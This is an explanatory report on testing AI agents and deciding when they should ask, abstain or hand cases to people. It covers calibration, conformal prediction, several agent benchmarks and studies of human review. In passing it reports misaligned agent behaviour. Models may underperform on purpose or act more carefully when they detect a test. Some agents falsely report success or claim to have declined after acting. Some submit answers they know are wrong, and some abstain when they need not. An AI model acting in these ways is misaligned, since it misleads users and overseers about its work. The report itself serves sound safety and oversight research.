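Testing an agent on live cases removes the need to choose representative ones. The agent receives cases as they arrive, while staff handle them as usual. It can look up records, but the software around it blocks any call that would change a record or send a message. Reviewers later compare the actions the agent proposed with what staff did. This block shouldn't depend on instructions given to the agent. Pan and colleagues recommend routing such calls through a separate control that the agent can't alter or switch off.

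A shop that handles 1,000 cases a day, 5% of them atypical, would collect 300 atypical cases in six days, though somebody would have to pick them out. A complaint that makes up one case in 10,000 would appear only about once every ten days. Staff also make mistakes, so when they and the agent disagree, a reviewer should judge both answers without knowing which came from the agent.

Conversations are harder to test this way. The agent might need to ask the customer with the broken chair whether she needs it by Saturday, but only the member of staff is talking to her. After the first reply, the conversation may differ from the one the agent would have had. Trial use therefore suits single decisions, such as whether to approve a refund, better than long exchanges.

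In a staged release, the agent then starts to act on a small share of cases, preferably with actions that staff can reverse. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot to full use. Each stage should last until the agent has handled enough atypical cases. If a company with 10,000 cases a day gives the agent 1% of them, the agent gets about five atypical cases a day and needs 60 days to reach 300. With 10% of the cases, it needs six days. Paul and Nandy report that silent failures went unnoticed for an average of 4.2 days, so a stage of only two or three days could easily end before anyone noticed one.

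A change to the system can make earlier test results out of date. Pan and colleagues say that a company should retest the affected parts whenever it changes the model, the instructions, a tool or the workflow.

### What testing can miss

Injected faults are usually simpler than real ones, just as simulated customers are more consistent than real people. Paul and Nandy cite a survey of 160 papers that found differences between real and simulated failures. Each AgentChaosBench run contains at most one fault, while real systems can have several at once and change over time.

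Published tests can enter the training data of later models. Kelly and colleagues released 112 of their questions and kept the other 432 private. Rabanser and colleagues recommend automatically generating new versions of a test, for example by renaming fields or changing the format of a tool's replies. The complaints a company receives are less likely to be in a model's training data if the company keeps them private.

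A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform on tests they detect. For a company deciding whether to release an agent, it would be worse if the agent were more careful during tests, because it would look safer than it is. More tests of the same kind wouldn't correct this. Trial use should help because the cases are real, but an agent might still notice that its actions have no effect.

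Finally, nobody can list every kind of case in advance. Suppose a shop gets 100 rare kinds of complaint, each making up 0.02% of its cases and together making up 2%. A random sample of 3,000 old cases would miss about 55 of the 100 kinds. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) develops limits on how common any single unseen kind could be, but many very rare kinds can still add up to a much larger share of cases.

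The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the share of new cases that will be of kinds missing from the sample. The tester counts the kinds that appear exactly once in the sample and divides by the number of cases. In this example, about 33 kinds would appear once among 3,000 cases, so the share would be roughly 1.1%. The estimate can't be used to predict what those cases will be, and it is reliable only if next year's complaints resemble last year's.

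## Whether an agent can tell that a case is beyond it

When testers haven't thought of a kind of case, the agent can still avoid harm if it notices the problem and then asks a question, declines to act (abstention) or passes the case to a person (escalation). To notice the problem, the agent or the software around it needs some signal that the case is unusual.

### Confidence in words and in probabilities

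The simplest method is to give the model the case and its own proposed action, and ask it for the probability that the action is right. These estimates are calibrated if they match the results, so that actions rated at 95% are right 95% of the time.

An agent's confidence can be well calibrated on average without showing which cases are beyond it. The agent in the earlier example succeeded on 98% of routine cases and 40% of atypical ones, or about 95% overall. If it stated 95% confidence in every case, it would be almost perfectly calibrated, but that number would be useless for finding the atypical cases.

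Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, report that models tend to state their confidence as high, round numbers and may adjust them to what the user seems to prefer. In the paper's tests of four models on runs of up to 50 steps, stated confidence didn't consistently do better than a baseline that used only the step number, and averaging over all steps hid overconfidence that appeared late in the runs.

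Even accurate confidence at each step doesn't show how likely the whole task is to succeed. Suppose a task has two steps and the agent gets each right 90% of the time. If both errors always occur in the same runs, 90% of runs succeed. If they never occur in the same run, only 80% succeed. An agent that states 90% confidence at each step is perfectly calibrated in both cases.

Developers can also look at token probabilities. Before a model writes each token (a fragment of text), it assigns a probability to every possible token, and multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole reply. In a variant, the software shows the model its own answer and reads the probability it assigns to the word "True". Some companies can't use these probabilities, because OpenAI doesn't release them for its reasoning models, as Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) note in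 *Knowing When to Abstain*.

A high probability means that a reply is typical of what the model has learned, so it is a poor guide to whether the reply is right when the case is unusual. For example, a model may well give a high probability to refusing to swap a broken chair for an identical one, because the refusal follows from the shop's written policy.

### Repeated runs and familiar cases

Software can also run the same case several times and see whether the agent reaches the same decision. Because one decision can have many wordings, the software first groups the answers by meaning. If p_i is the share of runs in group i, a common measure of disagreement, called semantic entropy, is

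H = − Σ p_i · ln p_i

If all ten runs make the same decision, H is 0. If five grant a refund, three offer an exchange and two refuse, H is 1.03, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three groups.

Ten runs cost about ten times as much as one. Actions are also harder to group than sentences. Lin and colleagues point out that two different database queries can return the same result, while the same tool call can have different results once something else has changed. Semantic entropy, like pass^k, misses errors that the agent always makes. For example, an agent that refuses every broken-chair request has a semantic entropy of zero.

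Another approach is to compare the new case with earlier ones, without using the agent's answer. Software converts the text of each case into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then measures how far the new case is from the most similar cases in the company's records. A large distance suggests that the case is unfamiliar.

Comparing a case with those on file works best when the whole case looks strange. A complaint about a broken chair reads much like thousands of others, and only the gap in the shop's policy makes it atypical. A simple refund request in a rare dialect may look unlike anything on file, although the agent could handle it easily. No signal based on what the agent has read can reveal a hidden record, such as the second reservation.

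### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction turns a score such as a token probability into a set of possible answers, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. A shop could build the sets as follows:

1. It collects old cases whose right action it knows, called the calibration set. For each case x with right action y, it computes s = 1 − f(x, y), where f(x, y) is the probability the model gave to that action.
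2. It sorts the scores. With 99 cases and a target of 90%, it takes the 90th smallest score as a threshold, q.
3. For a new case, the set contains every action with a score of q or less.

Suppose q is 0.8, so every action with a probability of at least 20% goes into the set. If the model assigns 55% to a refund, 35% to an exchange and 10% to a refusal, the set contains the refund and the exchange. The shop might let the agent act alone only when the set contains a single action.

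The set contains the right action with a probability of at least 90%, however poor the model is. The proof assumes that the 99 old cases and the new one are exchangeable, which means that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 (ignoring ties), so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest. The right action is in the set exactly when the score is among those 90.

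A case of a kind missing from the calibration set isn't exchangeable with the cases in it, so the proof guarantees nothing about it. If the model gives the right action a very low probability in such cases, their scores will nearly always rank above the 90th, and the sets will nearly always leave out the right action. The right action may not even be among the options the model chooses from.

Adding some atypical cases to the calibration set only partly solves this, because the guarantee is an average over all cases. Suppose the prediction sets contain the right action in 93% of routine cases and 40% of atypical ones. If 5% of cases are atypical, the average is just over 90%, which meets a 90% guarantee. If 20% are atypical, the average falls to 82%.

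The steps in an agent's run aren't exchangeable either, since each decision changes what the agent faces next. Lin and colleagues describe extensions for changed inputs, gradual drift and limited departures from exchangeability, but the standard methods don't directly cover runs in which every step depends on what came before.

Machcha and colleagues tried conformal prediction on medical exam questions, with a 90% target and 30% of the questions for calibration. They removed an essential detail from each question, added an option to abstain, or did both. Removing the detail should have made the sets much larger, because the model now knew less about the patient. In fact it had far less effect than adding the option to abstain. (Some of that larger effect may simply be due to having one more option to include.)

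Human annotators also judged when abstaining was the right choice on questions with missing details. Models abstained in only 13% of the cases where they should have, and 71% of their abstentions were appropriate. The exact percentages match 5 out of 38 and 5 out of 7, so the sample was probably tiny, but the models clearly abstained too rarely.

### HiL-Bench: asking about hidden gaps

Testers can measure whether an agent asks for help when it needs to. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 150 programming tasks and 150 database tasks that originally had complete instructions. Annotators removed facts or made them ambiguous or contradictory, creating three to five gaps in each task and 1,131 in all. One database task, for example, asks the agent to count "quick pit stops" without defining "quick".

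The agent can use a tool to ask a person questions. A language model with a list of the gaps plays the person. If a question targets a gap, the tool returns the missing fact. Otherwise it returns only "irrelevant question". Most gaps become visible only after the agent has started work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 normally asked about 61% of the gaps, but only 11% when it couldn't inspect the database.

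An agent could find every gap by asking about everything, but that would waste the person's time. The main score therefore combines precision P, the share of questions that target a real gap, with recall R, the share of gaps the agent asks about:

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which target different gaps. Its recall is 4/5 = 80% and its precision is 4/50 = 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88 = 14.5%. The ordinary average of 80% and 8% is 44%. An agent that found the same four gaps with five questions would have an Ask-F1 of 80%.

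These are the results for the database tasks. An agent passes a task if it succeeds in at least one of three tries.

| | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% | 32% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% | 22% |

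On the programming tasks, the same models passed 67–85% with full information and only 1–9% when they had to ask.

Much of the fall comes from how Trinh and colleagues chose the tasks. They kept a task only if models passed it at most 5% of the time without asking, and they rejected gaps that an experienced developer could fill with a standard value. In everyday work, a sensible guess is often good enough. An agent also has to resolve every gap to pass. If it independently asks about each of four gaps 61% of the time, it finds all four in 14% of runs and has a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three runs. That is close to Claude's 39%, so a moderate rate of missed gaps is enough to explain a very low pass rate.

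The two GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task on average and usually went ahead on a wrong assumption. Claude was better at noticing problems but didn't always act on them. In 8 of the 20 database failures that an AI judge attributed to pursuing the wrong goal or inventing facts, Claude had evidence that its answer was wrong and submitted it anyway, although it could have asked.

Newer models do much better. Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* ranks agents on these tasks, with Muse Wonder 1.0 first at 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3% and Grok 4.7 at 76.0%. GPT-6 Astra scores 65.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 59.0%. These figures appear to be the share of tasks passed in at least one of three tries.

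Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38% in this ranking but 24% in the paper, so the test procedure has probably changed. That wouldn't explain the gap between it and Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 77% in the same ranking. The paper's four models passed 77–87% of all the tasks when given full information. The best current agents therefore do about as well when they have to ask for missing information as models from early 2026 did when they were given all of it.

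Newer models may have been trained on some of the tasks, since two-thirds are public. An agent can also ask far too many questions without lowering its pass rate.

### Declining to act

Every HiL-Bench task has gaps, so the test can't show whether an agent recognises a task that has none. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of tasks to test whether an agent can recognise both kinds. In one version of each task, the agent has everything it needs. In the other, a single change, such as a missing detail or a contradiction between two records, makes it wrong to go ahead. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it acts in the first version and declines or asks a question in the second, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

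The researchers tested 17 models on 263 pairs. These are some of the results:

| | Acts when it should | Declines when it should | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Models that succeeded in the first version of a pair were no better at recognising that they should decline the second. If anything, they were slightly less likely to decline it. Models did fairly well when a tool was missing (67% of pairs) but badly when two sources of evidence conflicted (28%). They were no more careful when the task involved changing records than when the user only wanted a report.

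When agents should have declined, they went ahead in 19.7% of runs. In another 17.8%, they did nothing harmful but failed to tell the user that anything was wrong. In 2.6%, they took the action and then claimed to have declined, which is particularly dangerous because the user has no reason to check. Agents also acted before looking for problems. For example, when asked to cancel a flight and rebook, some cancelled it before finding that no suitable flight was available. Among failures where the warning sign appeared during the work, the agent had read it and carried on in 74%.

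Language models generated all the tasks, though human reviewers rated 94–98% of a sample as well designed. Each model tried each task only once. The newest models tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are several versions old. Given the progress on HiL-Bench, current models probably do better on these tasks too.

CAR-bench measures how consistently an agent recognises its limits. Kirmayr, Stappen and André (2026), in *CAR-bench*, simulated a car assistant with 58 tools and 19 rules. In 90 of the 240 original tasks, they removed a tool, a setting or a piece of information that the driver's request required, so the agent had to admit that it couldn't comply. GPT-5 did best, but it succeeded in all three tries on only 60% of these tasks. (*Policy as Code* (2026) reports that the test now has 254 public tasks.)

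Fifty other tasks contain an ambiguity. The agent must first try to resolve it from stored information, such as the driver's usual choice of route, and fails the task if it asks the driver unnecessarily. GPT-5 solved 68% of these tasks at least once in three tries, but only 36% all three times. The main cause of failure was acting too soon. Complaint-handling agents made the same mistake when they offered compensation before they knew the facts.

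Some agents also didn't tell the user what they couldn't do. GPT-4.1 falsely reported success in about 40% of the failures that Kirmayr and colleagues examined on the impossible tasks. GPT-5 more often failed to mention that it couldn't carry out a required step, such as checking the weather before opening the sunroof. The simulated driver caused failures in only 2–6% of GPT-5's runs.

### Too little information about a patient

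Caution also has drawbacks, which are easiest to see in medicine. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) introduced Safe-Psych, a test built from 1,048 anonymised notes from a psychiatric hospital in Romania. Two psychiatrists decided whether each note contained enough information for a diagnosis, and a third settled disagreements. They judged about 9% of the notes insufficient.

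Nine models then read the notes, with instructions to diagnose only if the evidence was sufficient. Most diagnosed more than 60% of the cases with insufficient evidence, and Gemma 3 27B diagnosed over 90% of them. Mistral 3.1 24B was more cautious, but it also abstained on nearly 60% of the cases that had enough evidence.

In 1,000 such cases, about 90 would contain too little information for a diagnosis. A model that diagnosed 60% of those would make 54 unsupported diagnoses. A model that abstained on nearly 60% of the other 910 would send more than 500 patients back to a doctor unnecessarily. Which is worse depends on how much harm each error does, but few hospitals would find either model useful.

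Presacan and colleagues also revealed the notes one section at a time, starting with the symptoms. With no instruction about asking for more information, GPT-5.4 requested it at the first stage in about a quarter of the cases that needed it, and Claude Opus 4.6 in more than half. Diagnoses made before the evidence was sufficient were less accurate than those made after. Telling models to ask or abstain reduced early diagnoses, but many patients then got no diagnosis at all.

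The psychiatrists disagreed about whether the evidence was sufficient in almost 10% of cases, so some of the models' errors are debatable. Safe-Psych also leaves out some rare cases because readers might have been able to identify the patients. It therefore measures how models handle incomplete notes about fairly ordinary patients, and models could do worse with unusual ones.

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten doctors and nine models marked the same answers to medical questions as correct or incorrect, or abstained. This is a different task from diagnosing patients. Doctors abstained more often on questions they found harder. Seven of the nine models abstained at most 0.51% of the time, and two of the strongest never did. Abstaining meant that the rater lacked the expertise to judge, so a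 model with broad medical knowledge had less reason to abstain than a neurologist. But even the best model disagreed with the doctors on some answers, so it was probably overconfident.

### Training a model to ask

Instructions mostly exchanged one kind of error for the other in Safe-Psych, but training may reduce both. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a mid-sized open model, to ask better questions. Ask-F1 is hard to use directly as a reward because the model would receive it only once, at the end of a task. The researchers therefore split it into parts:

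- 0.3 points for each question that targets a gap
- minus 0.1 points for each irrelevant or repeated question
- at the end, the share of gaps the model found

The agent that asks 50 questions and finds four of five gaps would earn 4 × 0.3 − 46 × 0.1 + 0.8 = −2.6 points. An agent that finds the same gaps with five questions would earn 4 × 0.3 − 0.1 + 0.8 = 1.9, and one that asks nothing would earn zero. The reward therefore discourages both asking nothing and asking too many questions.

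The researchers trained one version of the model on 120 database tasks and another on 120 programming tasks, then tested each on 30 new tasks of either kind. Precision, recall and the pass rate all rose on new tasks of the kind used in training. Each version also asked better questions about the other kind of task, though these gains were smaller. A model that had only memorised facts about databases wouldn't have improved at programming.

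Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve alone. A simpler explanation is that it learned what to expect from HiL-Bench. Annotators followed the same rules to create three to five gaps in every training and test task, so the model was always right to expect something to be missing. Testing it on pairs like those in AgentAbstain would show whether it could also recognise when nothing is missing.

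Truly novel cases also differ more fundamentally from the tasks in HiL-Bench, where somebody always has the answer and a well-aimed question is enough to get it. When a complaint is new to the whole company, the company may not have decided what should happen. The agent then has to recognise that it needs a decision from someone with authority, which the experiment didn't train or test.

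## When to hand a case to a person

Handing a case to a person takes staff time and makes the customer wait, so an agent that hands over every doubtful case is of little use, but one that never does will make expensive mistakes. If a company can put a price on hand-overs and mistakes, it can use simple arithmetic to work out when a hand-over is worth it. But it also has to know the agent's true chance of being right, which is often unknown for unusual cases.

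### The cost threshold

Let p be the agent's chance of being right, H the cost of a hand-over and E the cost of an error. Acting costs (1 − p) · E on average. Handing over costs H, assuming that the person gets the case right. The hand-over is cheaper when (1 − p) · E > H, which is the same as

p < 1 − H / E

If a hand-over costs $6 and an error costs $60, the agent should be at least 90% likely to be right before it acts (1 − 6/60 = 0.9). An agent that is right 95% of the time should act, because its errors cost an average of $3 per case, which is less than the hand-over. If it is right only 80% of the time, its errors cost an average of $12, so it should hand the case over. This threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so it would rise to 99% if an error cost $600 and a hand-over still cost $6.

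Suppose the agent reports 93% confidence in its answer to an unusual complaint but is right in only 60% of such cases. It acts, because 93% is above the threshold. Acting costs an average of 0.4 × $60 = $24, four times the cost of a hand-over.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that a constant bias in the agent's estimate has the same effect as a wrong threshold, and that a larger bias in the same direction causes greater losses. An agent that follows the 90% rule but overstates its chances by 33 points will act when its true chance is only 57%. Raising the threshold above 93% would make it hand over the unusual complaint, but also every routine case in which it reports 93% and is that reliable.

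### Eight models with different thresholds

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also measured where language models set the threshold when nobody tells them the costs. The study used four sets of real decisions with known outcomes: whether a hotel guest cancelled, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers found a comment toxic and which of two films a viewer preferred. A fifth set, about whom a self-driving car should save in an accident, served as a check. The model first made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or hand the case to a person. Each case came with a hint about accuracy, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700.

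All eight models handed over less often when the hint gave a higher accuracy. The accuracy at which a model handed over half the time, which the researchers called its implicit threshold, varied widely. It was about 53% for GPT-5-mini, 81% for Qwen3.5-397B and 91% for GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was over 100%, so they tended to hand over even when the hint gave an accuracy close to 100%. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold. With costs of $6 and $60, GPT-5-mini would probably act on the unusual complaint even if told that its chance of being right was only 60%.

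The researchers then removed the hints and used each model's hand-over rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%). GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimates for particular types of case ranged from 38 percentage points too low to 27 too high. The measure is indirect, since other factors may affect how often a model hands over cases.

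Telling a model the costs helped most when it also reasoned before choosing. The table shows how often two models made the cheaper choice when an error cost four times as much as a hand-over, which puts the threshold at 75%:

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither costs nor extra reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs only | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Extra reasoning only | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

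Fine-tuning worked even better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that showed how to take the accuracy from the hint, calculate the expected cost of acting and compare it with the cost of handing over. The model then made the right choice almost every time, even on the film decisions, which it hadn't seen in training.

Without the hint, accuracy fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it used an accuracy figure it had made up, usually between 75% and 85%. The 84% overstates how well the model chose, because it covers several cost ratios, and at the extreme ones almost any figure in that range leads to the right choice. When an error cost four times as much as a hand-over, the model was right only 48–68% of the time.

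An atypical case lacks this hint. A lender with thousands of good-credit applicants can measure how often a rule works for them, but a shop has no success rate for a kind of complaint it has never received. Newer models probably weigh costs better than the small or fairly old ones in this study, but they would still need an accuracy figure.

### When the person may also be wrong

The basic rule assumes that people don't make mistakes. If the person is right with probability q, a hand-over costs H + (1 − q) · E, and the agent should hand over when

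p < q − H / E

With the same costs, handing over a case is worthwhile only if the person is at least 10 percentage points more likely to be right than the agent. For the complaint that the agent gets right 60% of the time, handing over to a colleague who is right 95% of the time costs $9 on average, compared with $24 if the agent acts. Handing over to a new employee who is also right 60% of the time costs $30, so letting the agent act is cheaper.

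Learning-to-defer methods use past cases to estimate whether the model or the person is more likely to get a new case right. Some train the model and the hand-over rule together. Others train only the rule, which suits a company that rents its model. *Optimized Deferral* reports the common problem of favouring a few of the available experts for most cases.

According to *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026), the usual remedies also have a weakness because they change the mix of training cases, so the rule learns from a different mix than it will be used on.

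Mou and Wynn (2026) point out in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that most of these methods also treat a person's accuracy as fixed, although tiredness and bias change it. Their method takes the person's recent results into account. In tests on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech, it adapted to such changes better than earlier methods.

Learning to defer can catch a kind of case that the agent keeps getting wrong with high confidence, because it learns from results and doesn't have to rely on the agent's stated confidence. It can't do this for a new kind of complaint, because there are no results yet for either the agent or the staff.

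### Deciding again at each step

An agent learns more about a case as it works, so it doesn't have to decide only once. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, treats the choice as an optimal-stopping problem. At each step t, the agent has an estimate b of its chance of eventual success. It can hand over, or pay a small cost k for another step and decide again. The lowest expected cost from that point on is

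V_t(b) = min { H + (1 − q) · E, k + expected value of V_{t+1} }

At the last step, the agent can only hand over or act, so the threshold is the same as before, q − H / E. At earlier steps the best rule is also a threshold, but it can be much lower. In Shaikh's simulation of 40 steps, the threshold rose from 2% to 8% during the work and then jumped to 75% at the end. Another step took little effort and might settle the matter, so continuing made sense even when success looked unlikely.

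That patience is safe only because errors in the simulation do no harm until the final answer. A shop's agent might cancel a flight at step five, so it should apply the final, stricter threshold before any action it can't undo.

Shaikh also added failing cases that looked like successes. When these made up 30% of the failing cases, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The share of cases handed over also fell, from 47% to 37%, although more cases needed handing over.

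In a test with real models, a small coding model could hand any of 257 programming tasks to a larger one. The small model solved 62.3% alone. When it handed over 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through, the pair solved 74.7%, and together they wrote no more text than the small model had written alone. Letting the small model finish every task before deciding whether to hand it over produced about 40% more text for the same accuracy. Both models failed 43 of the tasks, so no hand-over rule could have solved those. The "expert" in this test was a model, not a person. Shaikh also used a single threshold throughout, so the test doesn't show whether changing it from step to step helps.

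Repeatedly deciding whether to hand a case to a person helps when a complaint looks routine until the customer adds a detail. It doesn't help with the broken chair if the agent is sure throughout that the policy forbids an identical replacement.

The same reasoning shows how long an agent should look for a missing fact before asking. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which there is a 60% chance that the records contain the fact, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if they do. The first search therefore has a 30% chance of success. After two failures the next search has a 14% chance, and after four only 4%, because each failure makes it more likely that the records don't contain the fact.

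For an agent with nothing else to do, the best policy is provably to ask a person for help after a set number of failures, which depends on how bad it is to interrupt someone. In one example, the agent should ask at once if an interruption is at most 1.5 times as bad as one period of delay, after one failure if it is three times as bad, and after three failures if it is eight times as bad. An agent with other work may need to ask sooner, because it can do that work while it waits.

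### Fixed triggers

A company can also list situations in which the agent must always hand over, however confident it is. Each trigger has a blind spot:

| Trigger | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to life | A patient who reports chest pain | The woman whose heart attack causes only sickness and tiredness |
| Legal threat | A customer who says she will sue | An injured customer who only asks for a refund |
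| Irreversible action | A payment or a cancelled flight | A wrong refusal, which changes nothing in the records |
| No matching rule | A complaint on a subject the policy never mentions | The broken chair, if the agent thinks the exchange rule covers it |
| Repeated failure | A tool that keeps returning errors | A tool that silently returns a wrong value |

A trigger for handing cases to a person doesn't have to be very precise to be worthwhile. Suppose an agent gets 98% of routine cases and 40% of atypical ones right, a handover costs $6, and an error costs $60. If people get the cases they receive right, handing over an atypical case saves an average of $30, and handing over a routine one wastes an average of $4.80. The trigger then pays for itself if at least one in seven of the cases it flags is atypical.

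The best evidence from real customers comes from Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly chose 302 of 647 service workers on its shopping site Taobao to supervise an agent that handled simple, standardised chats. Software handed a chat over when the request moved beyond what the agent could handle, or when the customer's words showed frustration or doubt. Workers could also take over whenever they liked. The researchers compared 11,069 of these chats with similar ones that people had handled from the start:

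| Reason for hand-over | Share of chats | Length of chat | Customer came back within a week | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request beyond the agent | 44% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Customer frustrated | 9% | +50% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| Worker chose to take over | 12% | +10% | −3 points (uncertain) | −0.52 |
| No hand-over | 35% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

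(The paper gives the changes in length as differences in logarithms, and these percentages are conversions.)

The trigger for requests the agent can't handle is close to "no matching rule". Chats handed over this way took longer, but customers were as satisfied as if a person had helped them throughout. The frustration trigger usually came late in the chat, and workers then wrote fewer messages than after other hand-overs. The researchers conclude that people should step in earlier.

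That is sensible advice, but the comparison exaggerates the harm. The frustration trigger selects chats in which the customer has become angry, while the matched chats only began similarly. Some of the angry customers would have given a low rating no matter who helped them. Current agents are also much better than those of 2024 and probably frustrate fewer people. Even so, a company that waits until a customer is angry before handing the chat to a person will often be too late.

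Triggers for danger have a mixed record. *Helping Customers in Distress* describes an agent that sorts urgent requests in a regulated business.

*Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports that, in synthetic scenarios, more than 90% of the agent's hand-overs were justified, and the agent made more than 90% of the hand-overs it should have made. Real patients and customers may be less explicit than those in the scenarios. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health showed its crisis message more often when a suicidal patient named no method than when the patient named one, the opposite of what a danger trigger should do.

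In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, 17 of the 23 under-triaged emergencies involved patients whose mental state was getting worse. Two chatbots recommended immediate admission to hospital but still chose a less urgent category, so software that read only the category would have missed both recommendations.

### Review of every case

In the most cautious design, a person checks everything, so the agent doesn't have to choose which cases to hand over. Google has tried two versions of this design with AMIE, a medical agent that interviews patients by text and suggests possible diagnoses.

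*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 patients who talked to AMIE before an appointment at a Boston clinic. A supervising doctor watched every conversation live and had to stop it if there was an immediate risk of harm to anyone, if the AI caused the patient serious distress, if the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop.

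No supervisor stopped a chat. Three made remarks to the patient, one to check for a possible emergency, one to explain when to seek emergency care, and one to correct the date of an operation. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 90% of patients, and its first choice was right for 56%.

With no stops in 100 chats, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule of three. The patients were also less varied than a clinic's usual ones, because staff had already screened out emergencies and the study excluded pregnancy and mental-health complaints. Two further patients revealed only during the chat that they wanted help with one of those excluded subjects rather than the problem they had booked for, so sorting cases at the start would have missed them.

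In the second version, a doctor reviews the case afterwards. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested this with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. AMIE took the history and drafted a diagnosis and a message, but it wasn't allowed to give the patient personal medical advice. It followed this rule in 90% of scenarios. The doctor could edit the draft and send it, or arrange a follow-up consultation.

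Reviewing took doctors about 40% less time than a full consultation by text had in an earlier study. Doctors accepted the message, sometimes after editing it, in 93.3% of scenarios. But their edits did not improve the diagnosis in 93.3% of scenarios and made it worse in 21.7%. Independent doctors judged the reviewer's decision appropriate only half the time, but the rate was lower still when human clinicians took the history under the same restrictions (40% for doctors, 28% for nurse practitioners and physician assistants).

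Review can catch a confident mistake that no trigger covers, as long as the reviewer has the evidence. If the agent never asked the woman with the heart attack about her jaw, the reviewer has to notice that the question is missing. AMIE asked about 64% of the danger signs it should have, more than either group of clinicians did. Reviewers also may not read what they receive. In 16 of the 60 surveys returned in the Boston study, doctors said they hadn't had a chance to look at AMIE's material before the appointment. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a larger trial with the healthcare provider Included Health, which should give stronger evidence.

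Reviewing every case makes sense for a hospital but rarely for a shop. If 5% of a shop's cases are atypical, the agent in the earlier example makes 49 errors in 1,000 cases, which cost $2,940. Reviewing all 1,000 would cost $6,000, which would be worthwhile only if an error cost more than about $122. Handing over just the 50 atypical cases would bring the total to $1,440, including the cost of the agent's 19 errors on routine cases.

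### One rule for an unusual complaint

A shop can combine these designs so that each catches some of the cases the others miss. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a useful division of labour for customer service. The language model's signals propose a hand-over, and the decision is made by ordinary software that counts earlier clarifications and requests for a person. That system resets its counts when the subject changes. For complaints, it is probably safer to keep them until the case closes, because a customer with several linked problems could otherwise go through repeated clarifications without reaching a person.

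A rule for the shop could work like this:

1. If the customer mentions an injury, a danger or legal action, the software hands the case over immediately.
2. If a fact is missing, the agent asks the customer or searches the records. After two failed attempts to find the same fact, it asks a colleague.
3. Before granting or refusing anything, the agent has to cite a written rule that mentions the customer's circumstances. If it can't, someone with authority decides.
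4. The agent acts alone only on kinds of complaint for which reviewed cases show that it is right at least 90% of the time. Otherwise a person approves its decision.
5. A person approves any large payment or irreversible action, whatever the agent's record.
6. Staff check a random sample of the cases that the agent handled alone.

The fourth step uses the agent's record instead of its stated confidence. By the rule of three, it takes about 30 reviewed cases without an error to show a success rate of at least 90%. A new kind of complaint therefore always goes to a person at first, even if the agent reports 93% confidence. The agent might still put a complaint in the wrong category, which is one reason for the random checks. Signals of uncertainty, such as disagreement between repeated runs, can send more cases to a person but shouldn't cancel any hand-overs.

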